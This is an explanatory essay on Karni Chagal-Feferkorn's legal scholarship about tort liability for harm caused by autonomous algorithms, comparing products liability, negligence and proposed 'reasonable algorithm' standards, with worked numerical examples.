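# Karni Chagal-Feferkorn on who should be liable when autonomous AI causes harm

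## The choice between products liability and negligence

Tort law decides when someone must pay for harm done to another outside a contract. Its rules for harmful acts by people differ from its rules for harmful goods, and software that makes decisions fits neither set neatly. If a physician's wrong diagnosis harms a patient, a court asks whether a reasonable physician would have made the same diagnosis. If a medical algorithm makes that diagnosis from the same record, the court asks whether the company that built the software is liable because the software was defective. The injury is the same, but the patient's lawyer has to prove different things, and could win one case and lose the other.

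Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, a legal scholar and attorney, made this comparison in *The Reasonable Algorithm* (2018), where she warned of anomalous results wherever people and algorithms can cause the same damage under different rules. Her doctoral research at the University of Haifa, supervised by Niva Elkin-Koren, had the same title, according to the Center for Cyber Law & Policy's *Karni Chagal*, a profile from her student years. She then held a postdoctoral fellowship in AI and regulation at the University of Ottawa, according to its *Karni Chagal-Feferkorn*. She has taught at the University of South Florida since 2025, and USF's *Karni Chagal-Feferkorn* lists her as an assistant professor of instruction in the college of AI, cybersecurity and computing.

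Her main writings on liability, in order, and the question each takes up:

- *The Reasonable Algorithm* (2018), in a University of Illinois law journal: whether an algorithm that replaces human judgment should face a standard like the one that applies to humans.
- *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* (2019), in the *Stanford Law & Policy Review*: which systems can stay under products liability and which call for something else.
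- *When Do Algorithmic Tortfeasors that Caused Damage Warrant Unique Legal Treatment?* (2020), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law of Algorithms*: when an algorithm that does harm (a "tortfeasor" is whoever commits a tort) needs rules of its own.
- *Tort Law* (2020), the next chapter of the same handbook: how a reasonableness standard would apply to algorithms.
- *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (2021), in a Michigan technology law journal: what that standard should contain, and whether it suits self-learning algorithms at all. She concludes that it generally does.
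- John Dudley's *Laws must keep up with fast-moving AI* (2026), an interview with her for her university: whether courts should treat an AI system like a coffee machine or more like a person.

### Negligence and the reasonable person

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to act as a reasonable person would have acted. A court compares the defendant's conduct with what this hypothetical person would have done in the same position, so someone who tried their best can still be negligent. If the defendant has special training, the court compares them with a reasonable member of their profession.

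Misreading a scan therefore does not by itself make a physician negligent. The patient has to show that a competent physician with the same scan and history would not have read it that way, and that the misreading caused the harm. Competent physicians often disagree, and one whose reasonable judgment turns out to be wrong is usually not liable.

Negligence already covers some of the harm that machines cause, but only through the conduct of the people around them. A hospital that ignores a warning about its software can be careless, and so can an engineer who skips a test. Courts do not ordinarily judge whether the machine's own choice was reasonable, because the law has traditionally treated machines as tools.

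The distinction between products liability and negligence mattered less when machines made few decisions. Chagal-Feferkorn points out that when a machine takes over a task from a person, the accidents that go with it move from negligence to products liability. Her example is a South Korean woman whose robot vacuum cleaner sucked up her hair while she slept on the floor. If a human cleaner had hurt her, the obvious claim would have been about the cleaner's fault, but because a robot did, the claim is about a product. Driving shows the same shift on a larger scale. Many crashes once involved both a fault in the car and a speeding driver, and a driverless car removes the driver's share of the blame.

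### Products liability and the three kinds of defect

Products liability law makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for harm caused by defective products. Chagal-Feferkorn cites a count of 42,789 such cases filed in the United States in 2017, more than that year's commercial, intellectual property, employment, antitrust, securities and bankruptcy cases combined.

Products liability developed because people injured by products often could not recover from the manufacturer. In 1842 an English court rejected the claim of a man hurt when a mail coach collapsed, because he had no contract with the party he was suing. As factories replaced local craftsmen, more injured people had bought from a shop or had bought nothing, and so had no contract with the manufacturer. In 1916, in a case against the carmaker Buick, New York's highest court dropped the contract requirement, but injured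 people still had to prove carelessness. Later courts adopted strict liability, which does not depend on whether the defendant was careless. They did so partly because production technology had become so complicated that an injured buyer could hardly find out what had gone wrong in the factory, let alone show whose fault it was.

Whether products liability is strict depends on the kind of defect.

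A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as the wrong material in one batch. Most states impose strict liability for such defects, so the maker is liable even if it took every possible care.

Failure to warn covers hidden dangers that the maker did not disclose and missing instructions for safe use. The maker must give reasonable warnings, but in the great majority of states it must warn only about risks it knew or should have known about, which is already close to a negligence standard.

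A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so it is present in every unit made to that design. Courts once decided these cases by the consumer expectations test, under which a product was defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The injured person did not have to prove carelessness, so this too was a form of strict liability. The test fit bystanders poorly, because they have no expectations about a product that somebody else bought. People hurt by the most obvious hazards could also lose, because consumers presumably expect an obvious danger.

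Most states have since moved to the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if a feasible, worthwhile alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks. Courts consider how likely and how severe the harm was, what the safer alternative would have cost, and how much harm it would have prevented. Manufacturers need not use the safest possible design. In 1974, for example, a Texas court said that a carmaker need not adopt a change that adds little to safety, makes the car ugly or unfit for its purpose, and adds "a small fortune" to the price.

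### Judging the design or judging the decision

Chagal-Feferkorn expects most harm by algorithms to involve design defects. A coding problem usually affects every copy of the software rather than a single unit, so the strict rule for manufacturing defects will rarely apply. In most states, courts would instead apply the risk-utility test to the misdiagnosed patient's claim, and Chagal-Feferkorn describes the general trend in American products liability as a move back toward negligence.

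For design cases in most US states, the contrast between a strict regime for things and a fault-based regime for persons largely disappears, so it is easy to misread Chagal-Feferkorn's work as a choice between the two. Under both regimes, harm that no sensible precaution would have prevented can go without liability. The regimes differ in what the court examines. Under the risk-utility test, it examines the maker's design, which was settled before the patient arrived. Under her proposed reasonable algorithm standard, which asks whether the algorithm's own decision was reasonable, it would examine what the algorithm concluded about that patient.

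To show a design defect, the patient's lawyer would need to identify an alternative design, perhaps one with different training data or a rule that sends doubtful cases to a human. Experts would then have to testify that the alternative was feasible, would have lowered a foreseeable risk and was worth its cost. To show that the algorithm's decision was unreasonable, the lawyer would start from the patient's record and argue that the diagnosis was not a reasonable one to draw from it. The algorithm itself would not pay damages in either case. In the interview with Dudley, Chagal-Feferkorn compared the second approach to examining whether a physician was negligent in order to determine whether the hospital is liable, with the developer in the hospital's position.

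A worked example in the 2019 article shows what the two inquiries have in common. A medical algorithm is certain which disease a patient has. In 99 cases out of 100 the disease clears up without treatment, and in the remaining case the untreated patient dies. Chagal-Feferkorn puts the harm of that death at 100 units and the side effects of needless treatment at 10. Over 100 such patients, then:

- treating everyone costs 99 × 10 = 990 units of harm;
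- treating no one costs 1 × 100 = 100 units.

Chagal-Feferkorn leaves out the side effects for the one patient who does need treatment, which would only widen the gap. The algorithm cannot identify that patient in advance, so the best policy is to leave everyone untreated. One patient in a hundred dies as a result, but the software is not defective. A physician who reasoned the same way from the same odds would also have a good answer to a negligence claim. An algorithm that works on probabilities will harm some people even when it does exactly what its users want, and that harm alone does not make its maker liable under either products liability or negligence.

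Now suppose the algorithm had treated everyone despite these odds, or had got the odds wrong by ignoring critical information available to it. Chagal-Feferkorn says we would probably call either one a defect. But we would be inferring that the software was badly designed from the fact that it made a bad decision. When the inference is this direct, it seems to make little difference whether a court examines the decision or the design.

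The choice between products liability and negligence matters more when the connection between a system's design and its decisions is loose. A self-learning system works out from past cases which facts matter and how much weight to give them, so it may weigh a patient's record in a way that its maker neither chose nor foresaw. It could make a diagnosis that no competent physician would defend, even though nobody can point to a feasible design that would have prevented it. The patient would then lose under products liability, where the court examines the design, but win under negligence, where it examines the decision. The reverse could happen if the diagnosis was defensible but one cheap extra check would have made the system safer. Chagal-Feferkorn proposes a purposive test to identify the systems that may need different treatment, classifying each system by how its features affect the aims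 of products liability.

American courts have not settled whether products liability or negligence should apply. Chagal-Feferkorn told Dudley that plaintiffs have alleged that an autonomous vehicle was itself negligent when it turned one way rather than the other, but that no court had ruled on the claim. Rulings may be slow to come. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in Drexel News Blog's *Q+A* (2025) that most current tort disputes over AI settle before a judge decides them. The European Union has chosen products liability for certain harms and uses, through its directive on the subject.

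### Safety, compensation and the chilling effect

Chagal-Feferkorn weighs three considerations throughout: promoting safety, compensating victims and avoiding a chilling effect, in which the prospect of liability makes useful technology too costly or risky to build or use.

The argument from safety is that a manufacturer that may have to pay damages will build a safer product. The manufacturer is also best placed to do so, because it knows how the product works and can inspect and test it, which a consumer cannot. The argument for compensation is partly about fairness. A company that markets goods to the public takes on a special responsibility to the people those goods may injure, and buyers have relied on its advertising about safety. The argument is also practical, because the company can insure against the loss or spread it over all its customers through slightly higher prices, while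 an uninsured victim would bear all of it.

In the 2019 article, Chagal-Feferkorn describes avoiding a chilling effect as an interest that competes with safety and compensation. She discusses it with them among the "rationales" of products liability because it helped to shape the rules. On her account, products liability moved back toward negligence partly because of worries that it would impede innovation and that more safety would make products more expensive or harder to use. The 2021 article likewise treats safety and compensation as the goals of tort law, and the encouragement of beneficial technology as something to balance against them.

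## When should an algorithm be treated as a product?

Lawyers have long treated an aircraft's autopilot as a product. After an Asiana Airlines plane crashed in San Francisco in 2013, passengers sued Boeing for products liability over an automatic throttle that had allegedly failed. Yet several scholars have argued that a driverless car, which also steers itself, needs different rules. In her 2019 article, Chagal-Feferkorn tried to find what separates the two. She called the systems that may need different treatment "thinking algorithms", and most of the article is about how to recognize them.

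### Why autonomy is a poor dividing line

Most scholars who had touched on the question focused on autonomy, roughly how much a system can do without a person. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed defining a "smart robot" partly by its ability to adapt to its environment. Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health science, considered whether a machine itself determines how to complete its task. Sahara Shrestha, in the *George Mason Law Review*, likewise distinguishes harms caused by "automated" AI from those caused by "autonomous" AI.

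Chagal-Feferkorn points out that machines adjusted to their surroundings long before computers existed. Some old windmills fed in more grain as the wind strengthened, and a modern pillow can inflate when its microphone picks up snoring. Neither the windmill nor the pillow seems to need special tort rules.

Autonomy is also hard to measure, because engineers and lawyers have proposed many scales for it. One has ten levels, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts without regard to the person. Others rate how well a machine copes with conditions that nobody programmed it for. A US Air Force laboratory's scale reserves its top levels for machines that are aware of their surroundings. A system can score high on one scale and low on another, or score differently at each stage of a task. For example, a military drone may find targets in bad weather without help but need a human's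 permission to strike. Autonomy can also depend on the user. A driver who treats GPS directions as a suggestion near home may follow them without question in an unfamiliar city.

A court that relied on autonomy would have to choose among these scales, estimate a score on each and decide how much weight to give each one. A result near the middle would not help it decide. If the court used only one or two measures, it could get absurd results. For example, a Roomba robot vacuum replaces a human cleaner, chooses its own direction and arguably does a better job. It is autonomous by those measures, but Chagal-Feferkorn doubts that it needs a special liability regime.

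Better scales might fix these problems, but they would not answer her last objection. Even a precise score would measure only how autonomous the system was, so a court still would not know whether products liability would do any good.

### Is it a product, and does it have a defect?

Two more basic objections to using products liability at all are that an algorithm is not a product and that the harm it causes need not come from a defect.

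American courts have disagreed about whether information can be a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply products liability to an encyclopedia of mushrooms that had misled a reader into eating poisonous ones. Other courts treated aeronautical charts as products. Courts were more willing to treat information as a product when it came as part of a physical object, when the seller mass-produced it, or when errors in it could be dangerous. Thinking algorithms often meet all three conditions, so Chagal-Feferkorn thought courts would very likely accept them as products.

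Later developments support her. The EU's new product liability directive expressly lists software as a product, including any AI, according to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime*. In the United States, the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI* allowed a product claim to proceed against the developer of a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide. The court held that the app could count as a product and that the claims concerned its design rather than the content of its speech, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

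The objection about defects is harder to answer, because even the right policy can let a patient die, as in the earlier medical example. In Chagal-Feferkorn's more extreme case, an algorithm can either scratch 99 people out of 100, at one unit of harm each, or kill one person, at 100 units. It should choose the scratches, because 99 units of harm are fewer than 100. The algorithm would then hurt almost everyone it dealt with, even though it had no defect.

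She answers that ordinary products also do harm without being defective. A worn tire can burst and kill someone even though its maker gave proper warnings about when to replace it. Algorithms can also have real defects, and products liability remains relevant to those. But she concedes that harm without a defect may be inherent in thinking algorithms, as it is not in tires. If so, slow and expensive lawsuits about defects may be an inefficient way to deal with it. Products liability would then be a poor fit for some systems, though it could still apply to them.

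### Where the maker loses foresight and control

In her purposive test, Chagal-Feferkorn considers how each feature of a system affects safety, compensation and the risk of a chilling effect. Most of her analysis concerns safety. The threat of damages can make a product safer only if its maker can improve it, and makers are less able to improve a system whose behavior they cannot foresee or control.

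She illustrates the problem with a "robo-doctor", an imagined system that replaces a physician entirely. The maker of a coffee machine has a short list of dangers to check, such as water that is too hot, but the maker of a robo-doctor would have to prepare for countless combinations of symptoms, medical histories and drug shortages, as well as faulty readings from other devices. Medical research changes constantly, and experts disagree about the right treatment even when they have the same facts. A system that checked for every rare disease might also be too slow to use.

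To find out where foresight and control disappear, Chagal-Feferkorn breaks a decision into the four stages of the military strategist John Boyd's OODA loop: observe, orient, decide and act. Even a power drill goes through these stages in a primitive way. It registers that someone has pressed the button, checks that the safety lock is off, and starts drilling, but people have dictated every step. Her test depends on how many stages a system carries out in ways that people have not fully dictated.

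Chagal-Feferkorn compares two pairs of systems. The first pair is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, and a future radiation machine that would learn from past cases and choose each patient's dosage itself. The Therac-25 gave six patients in the United States and Canada overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing three. One of its bugs made it miss any correction the operator entered during the eight seconds it took to set the magnets. The second pair is a traditional GPS device, which calculates routes from stored maps, and Waze, a navigation app that also learns from its users' reports.

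At the **observe** stage, the Therac-25 used only the settings its operator entered. A self-learning machine might find its own sources, including medical publications its maker has never heard of, and start to collect unexpected kinds of information, such as the day of the week a patient left the hospital. The maker of a GPS device supplies its maps, while Waze relies on reports from millions of strangers, some of whom may lie, perhaps to keep traffic off their own street. But live reports also help the maker, because stored maps go out of date and Waze can quickly register that a road has closed.

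In the **orient** stage, the system works out what its information means. The maker loses control when the machine learns for itself how much weight to give each fact, such as how far a patient's allergies should affect the dosage. Heavy computation alone does not reduce the maker's control, since the maker can still set those weights. Waze differs little from GPS at this stage. It may give more weight to 300 reports of a jam on a quiet country road than to two reports at a busy intersection, but its maker set that rule in advance.

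**Decide.** Suppose the radiation machine is considering two dosages:

- One succeeds 90% of the time and does 3,000 units of harm when it fails, so its expected harm is 10% × 3,000 = 300 units.
- The other succeeds 80% of the time and does 1,000 units of harm when it fails, so its expected harm is 20% × 1,000 = 200 units.

The dosage that works more often also has the higher expected harm. If the units stand for pain rather than money, we can't tell which dosage is better by arithmetic alone. The machine may also be 95% confident in its figures for the 90% dosage but only 70% confident in its figures for the alternative.

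The maker could keep control by fixing the rules for such choices and requiring the machine to call a physician whenever its confidence is low. But in a trauma unit, a patient could die while waiting for the physician, and if the machine already does better than physicians, deferring to them would make the results worse. Medical systems often have no harmless way to be cautious. Waze also has to decide quickly, but its maker can have it exclude a road that may be dangerous until someone confirms that it is safe, and drivers lose only a little time.

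**Act.** Carrying out the decision makes little difference to the analysis. A surgical robot that only executes movements and does not learn is as predictable as a traditional product, unless it has a bug.

The Therac-25 shows that a predictable design can still be unsafe. It belongs with traditional products because its maker could foresee and control what it was supposed to do, so the threat of liability gave the maker a reason to find and fix the bugs.

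Even when makers do not understand a system, they can sometimes improve it by trying different designs and counting the failures. For driverless cars, they can compare accidents per mile. This is harder for an algorithm that recommends bail, because courts can count the defendants who broke the rules after release but not those who stayed in jail and would have behaved well.

### The eight questions

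Chagal-Feferkorn turned this analysis into eight yes-or-no questions. A plus sign marks a feature that makes the aims of products liability harder to achieve. She tried the questions on four systems, with these results:

| Question | Roomba | Autopilot | Autonomous vehicle | Robo-doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are its success rates impossible to measure? | – | – | – | – |
| Is it responsible for more than two OODA stages? | – | – | + | + |
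| Does it choose what type of information to collect? | – | – | ? | + |
| Does it choose its own sources? | – | – | – | + |
| Do its sources change constantly? | – | – | – | + |
| Does it replace professionals in a complex field? | – | ? | ? | + |
| Are its decisions a matter of life and death? | – | + | + | + |
| Must it decide in real time? | – | + | + | ? |
| Total | 0 | 2, and one ? | 3, and two ? | 6, and one ? |

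The fewer plus signs a system has, the stronger the case for keeping it under products liability. The Roomba has none because its maker decided what data its sensors collect and how it interprets that data, and its random changes of direction are rarely urgent or dangerous. The robo-doctor gets a question mark for real-time decisions because it would have to make them in an emergency but not at an annual checkup. The question about professionals mainly concerns compensation, since lawsuits over professional judgment need more expert witnesses.

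Chagal-Feferkorn did not score today's AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Suppose, in an example that is not hers, that someone asks an agent to order the week's groceries. The agent decides what it needs to know, which websites to consult, how to weigh what it finds and what to buy, and the websites constantly change. That gives it four plus signs. It gets no plus sign for measurability, because the customer can easily see whether the right food arrived, or for urgency, because the agent can stop and ask.

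Now suppose the same person has a heart condition and asks the agent to choose and order a cold remedy. The agent is doing some of a pharmacist's work, and a bad choice could kill, so the total rises to six. Measurability becomes a question mark, because the customer might blame the illness for harm the remedy caused. The same software now has the robo-doctor's score. This suggests that the test classifies uses of a system rather than the system itself, and a general-purpose agent has many uses.

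Some scholars would resist moving agents away from products liability. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people often assume. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) accepts, as Chagal-Feferkorn does, that imperfect decisions will inevitably do some harm, but concludes that tort law needs only refinement. An agent's maker can also keep more control than the score implies. It could limit the agent to approved websites, which would remove a plus sign, or require the customer's consent before each purchase. The score therefore depends partly on how much freedom the maker chooses to give the system, and it seems odd that a maker could weaken the case for products liability by giving up control.

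### How much the score can settle

All the plus signs count equally, even though some features surely matter more than others. Several questions also overlap. Choosing the type of information, choosing the sources and using sources that change are all ways a maker can lose control of the observe stage, and they can also contribute to the plus sign for OODA stages. This is why an agent that buys groceries gets more plus signs than a driverless car, which could kill someone.

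The test also has no cut-off score. A score of zero or six gives a fairly clear signal, but the test does little to distinguish an autopilot from a driverless car, the comparison that opens the article. The car gets just one more plus sign and one more question mark than the autopilot.

The scores also depend on judgment. Chagal-Feferkorn criticizes autonomy for being a matter of degree, but whether a field is "complex" or a source "dynamic" is also a matter of degree. She writes that road conditions change constantly, yet she gives the car no plus sign for changing sources, because the need for updates is greater in medicine. Someone else could reasonably give the car five plus signs instead of three. Still, her questions are easier to argue about than a general impression of autonomy, and each has some connection to the purpose of products liability. The test is more convincing as a rule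 of thumb than as a formula, and the Center for Cyber Law & Policy described her project at an early stage as an attempt to provide "rules of thumb".

On the question about life and death, a risk to life counts against products liability. This seems backwards, because the threat of damages should matter most where mistakes kill. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor writing in Lawfare, also reasons from the principles behind products liability, but treats grave and widespread risk as a reason to apply it. Chagal-Feferkorn's reason is that a maker may have to sacrifice performance to make a system more predictable. The maker might stop the radiation machine from finding its own sources, for example, or make it wait for a physician. A similar sacrifice in a vacuum cleaner would leave the floor dirtier, but in a machine that saves lives, it might mean that some patients die who would otherwise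 have lived.

That is a good reason not to insist on predictability, but a weaker reason to give up products liability. Under the risk-utility test, a maker need not adopt a change that does more harm than good. Makers might still be too cautious because they fear lawsuits, a danger Chagal-Feferkorn raises when she discusses the chilling effect. Her reason is also strongest when the system already does better than people. She mentions this comparison in her analysis, but it is not one of the eight questions, so a dangerous system with a poor record gets the same plus sign as one that saves lives.

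Chagal-Feferkorn calls the test's list of features an initial one. She says that her scores rest on assumptions about how the systems work and that different autopilots could score differently. She also says that her analysis does not conclusively show which systems should stay under products liability.

A high score shows that products liability fits badly, but another rule may not fit any better. A maker that cannot predict its robo-doctor's choices will not be able to predict them under a different rule. Chagal-Feferkorn lists several alternatives, including no-fault insurance and treating the maker like an employer, a parent or the owner of a dangerous animal, but she leaves the comparison for others. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, warns that if nobody's carelessness caused the harm, innocent victims may have to bear the cost.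 He would instead hold whoever deployed the machine liable for its wrongs, much as an employer is liable for an employee's. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use negligence, products liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the setting.

Chagal-Feferkorn proposed her own alternative, the reasonable algorithm standard, in 2018. In 2026, she told Dudley that AI systems are neither people nor products that act exactly as directed, and she still presented the choice of framework as an open question.

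## Judging the algorithm as if it were a person

The proposal that Chagal-Feferkorn made in 2018 starts from a complaint about unequal treatment. Her argument runs roughly like this:

- Algorithms now replace human discretion and even professional judgment, so a person and an algorithm can do the same harm in the same role.
- Tort law still treats the algorithm as a "mere tool", so the rules for a victim's claim depend on whether a person or an algorithm did the harm.
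- Where people and algorithms are interchangeable, different rules produce anomalous results.
- Courts should therefore judge an algorithm's decisions by the standard of a "reasonable algorithm", much as they judge people by that of a reasonable person or a reasonable professional.

Treating machines as tools made sense for a long time. In *Tort Law*, Chagal-Feferkorn recalls that the machines of the Industrial Revolution took over manual work, and that they did damage when they malfunctioned, were poorly designed or were misused. A medical algorithm can give a wrong diagnosis even when none of these problems is present.

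The last step of the argument is the weakest. An anomaly is a reason to bring two rules together, but not a reason to prefer either one. A legislature could also remove the anomaly by making physicians strictly liable for wrong diagnoses. Or it could decide that the difference is fair, since a software company can spread the cost of an injury over thousands of customers. To justify a reasonableness standard, Chagal-Feferkorn also needs to show that products liability works badly for these systems, and her 2019 article on thinking algorithms supplies part of that case.

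The two arguments do not cover the same machines, though. The woman whose robot vacuum cleaner sucked up her hair is a clear example of the anomaly, but the Roomba scores zero on the eight questions, so it would stay under products liability. The natural way to reconcile the two arguments is to tolerate the anomaly wherever products liability still works.

### Who pays for an unreasonable decision

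An algorithm is not a person and owns nothing, so a finding that it acted unreasonably might seem pointless. When Chagal-Feferkorn first proposed judging algorithms by whether they acted reasonably, she noted that the few existing references to the idea were mostly dismissive.

One possible answer comes from the hospital analogy in her interview with Dudley. A hospital may have to pay for its physician's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong, and a developer could likewise have to pay when its software unreasonably misreads a scan. Holding the developer liable in this way doesn't require believing that the software deserves blame or could pay damages itself.

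Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, arrives at much the same arrangement. Because computers are property, have no property rights, and would not react to the threat of damages as a person might, he would have the manufacturer and the rest of the supply chain pay, and use existing products liability rules to divide the damages among them. He prefers this to making the computer's owner pay because owners may be the most likely victims and manufacturers are better placed to improve the product.

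The analogy is weaker for prevention. A physician who fears a lawsuit can take more care with the next scan, and the hospital can retrain or dismiss one who does not. The threat of a lawsuit cannot deter software, so all the pressure falls on the developer, who may have sold it years earlier to a hospital that now decides how to use it. Huberman, who would hold whoever deployed the machine liable, would presumably make the hospital, rather than the developer, answer for the software as it does for the physician.

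Other writers want negligence law to focus on people. An article in Lawfare argues that negligence claims should target those who build AI, because focusing on the technology lets engineers distance themselves from the harm. Ketan Ramakrishnan defends, with qualifications, applying negligence law to companies that develop and release foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots and agents. The worry about engineers has some force, since a trial about one diagnosis might never examine whether somebody skipped a test during development. But a patient can sue a hospital both for its physician's mistake and for its own carelessness in hiring that physician, and a court could presumably treat a developer the same way.

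An algorithm's lack of a mind is less of an obstacle to applying a reasonableness standard than it seems. In 1837, an English court refused to apply a lower standard to a defendant who lacked normal intelligence, partly because courts can hardly measure each person's abilities. Abbott relies on that tradition when he argues that accident victims care how a computer acted, not what it was "thinking". He calls the word "reasonable" an anthropomorphism that merely helps people picture the comparison.

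### What to compare the algorithm with

By 2021, several scholars had suggested a reasonable algorithm standard, but Chagal-Feferkorn found that none had dealt with how to apply it in practice. In an article that year, she examined the reasonableness standard in light of algorithms' strengths and weaknesses compared with people. She proposed a concrete version for decision-makers that allows for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions.

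A medical example (not one of hers) shows why the differences matter. Suppose software examines a chest scan and misses a tumor so faint that most radiologists would miss it too. A court that compared the software with a reasonable radiologist would excuse the error. But software does not get tired, and excusing it looks too lenient if rival programs reliably find such tumors. Now suppose the software misses a large tumor that any radiologist would have noticed, even though it makes fewer mistakes than radiologists overall. A court would fault the software if it used the reasonable radiologist as the benchmark, but not if it compared overall records.

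### Abbott's reasonable computer

Abbott cares most about preventing accidents. He argues that the law should encourage automation wherever computers are safer than people, and that strict liability discourages it. If a human driver and a computer cost a business the same, the business has a reason to prefer the human, because a victim would have to prove that the human was careless, whereas proving a defect would be enough if the computer caused the harm.

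To show how much is at stake, he imagines two vehicles that each travel 10 billion miles. One has a human driver who causes one death per 100 million miles, and the other is driven by a computer that causes one per billion.

- With one human and one computer driving, 100 + 10 = 110 people die.
- If the computer becomes ten times safer but the human keeps driving, 100 + 1 = 101 people die.
- If a second copy of the original computer replaces the human, 10 + 10 = 20 people die.

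At some point, replacing human drivers saves more lives than improving the computers. Abbott would accept a weaker incentive to improve computers in return for faster adoption.

The arithmetic is right, but the case for the policy depends on how much liability slows adoption. Abbott describes the current law for computers as strict liability, but most states already use the risk-utility test for design defects, so manufacturers would save less from a move to negligence than he suggests. In some cases the move could cost them more, because he says victims have a right to demand careful conduct however well the maker designed the computer.

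He would not move every machine to negligence. He compares three accidents with cranes:

- A human operator drops a steel frame on a passerby after mistaking the drop-off point. The operator is at fault.
- A crane tips over during normal use. Its manufacturer is strictly liable.
- An unmanned crane under a computer's control drops a frame in the wrong place. The law now treats this like the crane that tipped over, but Abbott thinks that it has more in common with the operator's mistake, because the computer has taken over the operator's job.

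His dividing line is independence and control, meaning that someone gives the machine a task and the machine determines how to carry it out. Predictability is irrelevant, because a pedestrian run over by a driverless car suffers the same harm whether the car followed a programmer's fixed rules or learned behavior that nobody foresaw.

Chagal-Feferkorn's test gives great weight to the maker's foresight and control, so she and Abbott would probably disagree about a driverless car that ran entirely on fixed rules. On her eight questions, the car would lose its plus sign for OODA stages and score about the same as an autopilot. Abbott would treat it like any other driverless car. They would also disagree about the Roomba, which chooses its own path and does a job a person could do, if its maker could prove it was safer than a human cleaner. Each dividing line suits its author's purpose. Abbott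 wants to get safer machines into use, so a court can ignore how they work inside, while Chagal-Feferkorn wants manufacturers to take precautions, so it matters a great deal whether they can foresee what the machine will do.

Abbott's proposal also differs in requiring proof of safety, which has no counterpart in the eight questions. Strict liability remains until the manufacturer proves, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the computer is safer on average than a person. Only the overall record counts, so a car that has fewer crashes than people but hits white cars more often would still qualify. Plaintiffs can challenge the proof. If Tesla had predicted one death per 200 million miles and plaintiffs showed that the actual rate was one per 50 million, strict liability would return.

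However, Abbott expects a supplier to be liable in negligence if its software misses a lung cancer that a physician should have detected, even if the software is generally better than physicians. The patient with the large tumor would probably win under his approach.

The benchmark changes over time. In Abbott's example, a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car traveling at 40 miles an hour. The car covers about 59 feet each second, so a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 88 feet before braking. If no reasonable driver could have stopped in the remaining 62 feet, a human driver who hit the child would not be liable today. If a computer was driving, and its manufacturer had proved that it was safer than people, Abbott would at first compare it with the same reasonable driver, so the manufacturer might escape liability too.

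Once automation is practical as well as safer, Abbott would judge both people and computers by what a reasonable computer would have done. In his example, a self-driving car stops in about 100 feet, so the human driver would be liable for not stopping that quickly, even though no human could. Abbott accepts this because below-average drivers are already liable when their best is not good enough, and most people would become below-average drivers. He makes exceptions where no computer was available or where it cost too much, as a $1 million car would. An Audi that drove itself into the child would have to match other self-driving cars, such as Volvos. He leaves open whether the standard should be the customary, the average or the safest technology, a choice that could decide the case of the patient with the faint tumor.

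Chagal-Feferkorn and Abbott agree that a court should examine whether the machine's decision or act was reasonable, and that a company should pay if it wasn't. But she proposed her standard for algorithms, while he would eventually apply his to people as well.

### Comparing accident rates

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, finds fault with both human and computer benchmarks. A human benchmark is too low, because AI can and should outperform people on many tasks, and there are often too few other algorithms to provide a meaningful baseline. He would therefore consider an algorithm negligent if its injury rate exceeded the combined rate for all the people and AI systems engaged in the same activity.

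For example, suppose people drive 900 million miles with 2 crashes per million, and AI systems drive 100 million miles with 1 crash per million. Together they have 1,800 + 100 = 1,900 crashes in a billion miles, so the baseline is 1.9 per million. A self-driving system with 1.5 crashes per million miles would pass. If people later drive only 100 million miles and AI systems drive 900 million, at the same rates, the total falls to 200 + 900 = 1,100 crashes and the baseline to 1.1 per million. The same self-driving system would then fail. Diamantis counts this gradual tightening as an advantage, and argues that his standard would lead firms to release every algorithm that makes people safer overall, and no others.

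In an interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis confirmed that if a self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, the firm would owe nothing as long as the car caused fewer accidents than the baseline. A court would not need to find out whether the car could have stopped for the child.

This rule is clear, but it gives up much of what makes a reasonableness standard attractive to victims. The patient with the large tumor would get nothing because the software had done well with other patients, whereas a physician with an excellent record is still liable for one careless mistake. This brings back the anomaly Chagal-Feferkorn complained about, but now in the algorithm's favor. A small difference in crash rates can also decide whether a firm pays at all. If the baseline is 1.9 crashes per million miles, a firm whose cars crash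 1.8 times owes nothing, while one whose cars crash 2.0 times pays for all the accidents they cause. The rule also requires courts to count injuries, which they often can't do for systems such as those that recommend bail.

### When the machine surprises its maker

Negligence usually covers only harm that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. This seems to give the maker of a self-learning medical system an easy defense, because it can say that nobody at the company expected the system to choose the dosage that harmed the patient. A physician who relied on the system may have a similar defense, because they could not see how it reached its answer. If both defenses succeed, the patient gets no compensation.

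Returning to products liability would not necessarily help. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, treats foreseeability as a requirement of negligence, products liability and strict liability. She also observes that scholars of AI liability have largely avoided the question of causation because it is hard to decide whether AI caused a given accident.

Liability can depend on whose foresight the court considers. In 2018, an injured motorcyclist accused a robot-driven vehicle of "negligent driving". If a court examined only the manufacturer's conduct in such a case, the manufacturer could argue that it had not foreseen the maneuver. A court that examined the driving could instead consider whether a reasonable driver in the same position would have foreseen the danger, and the answer would often be obvious. Similarly, a hospital can be liable for its physician's mistake even if it had no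 warning of it. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) argues that the known erratic behavior of AI models should not excuse a model or its human handlers, because courts do not lower the standard for a person with a history of erratic behavior.

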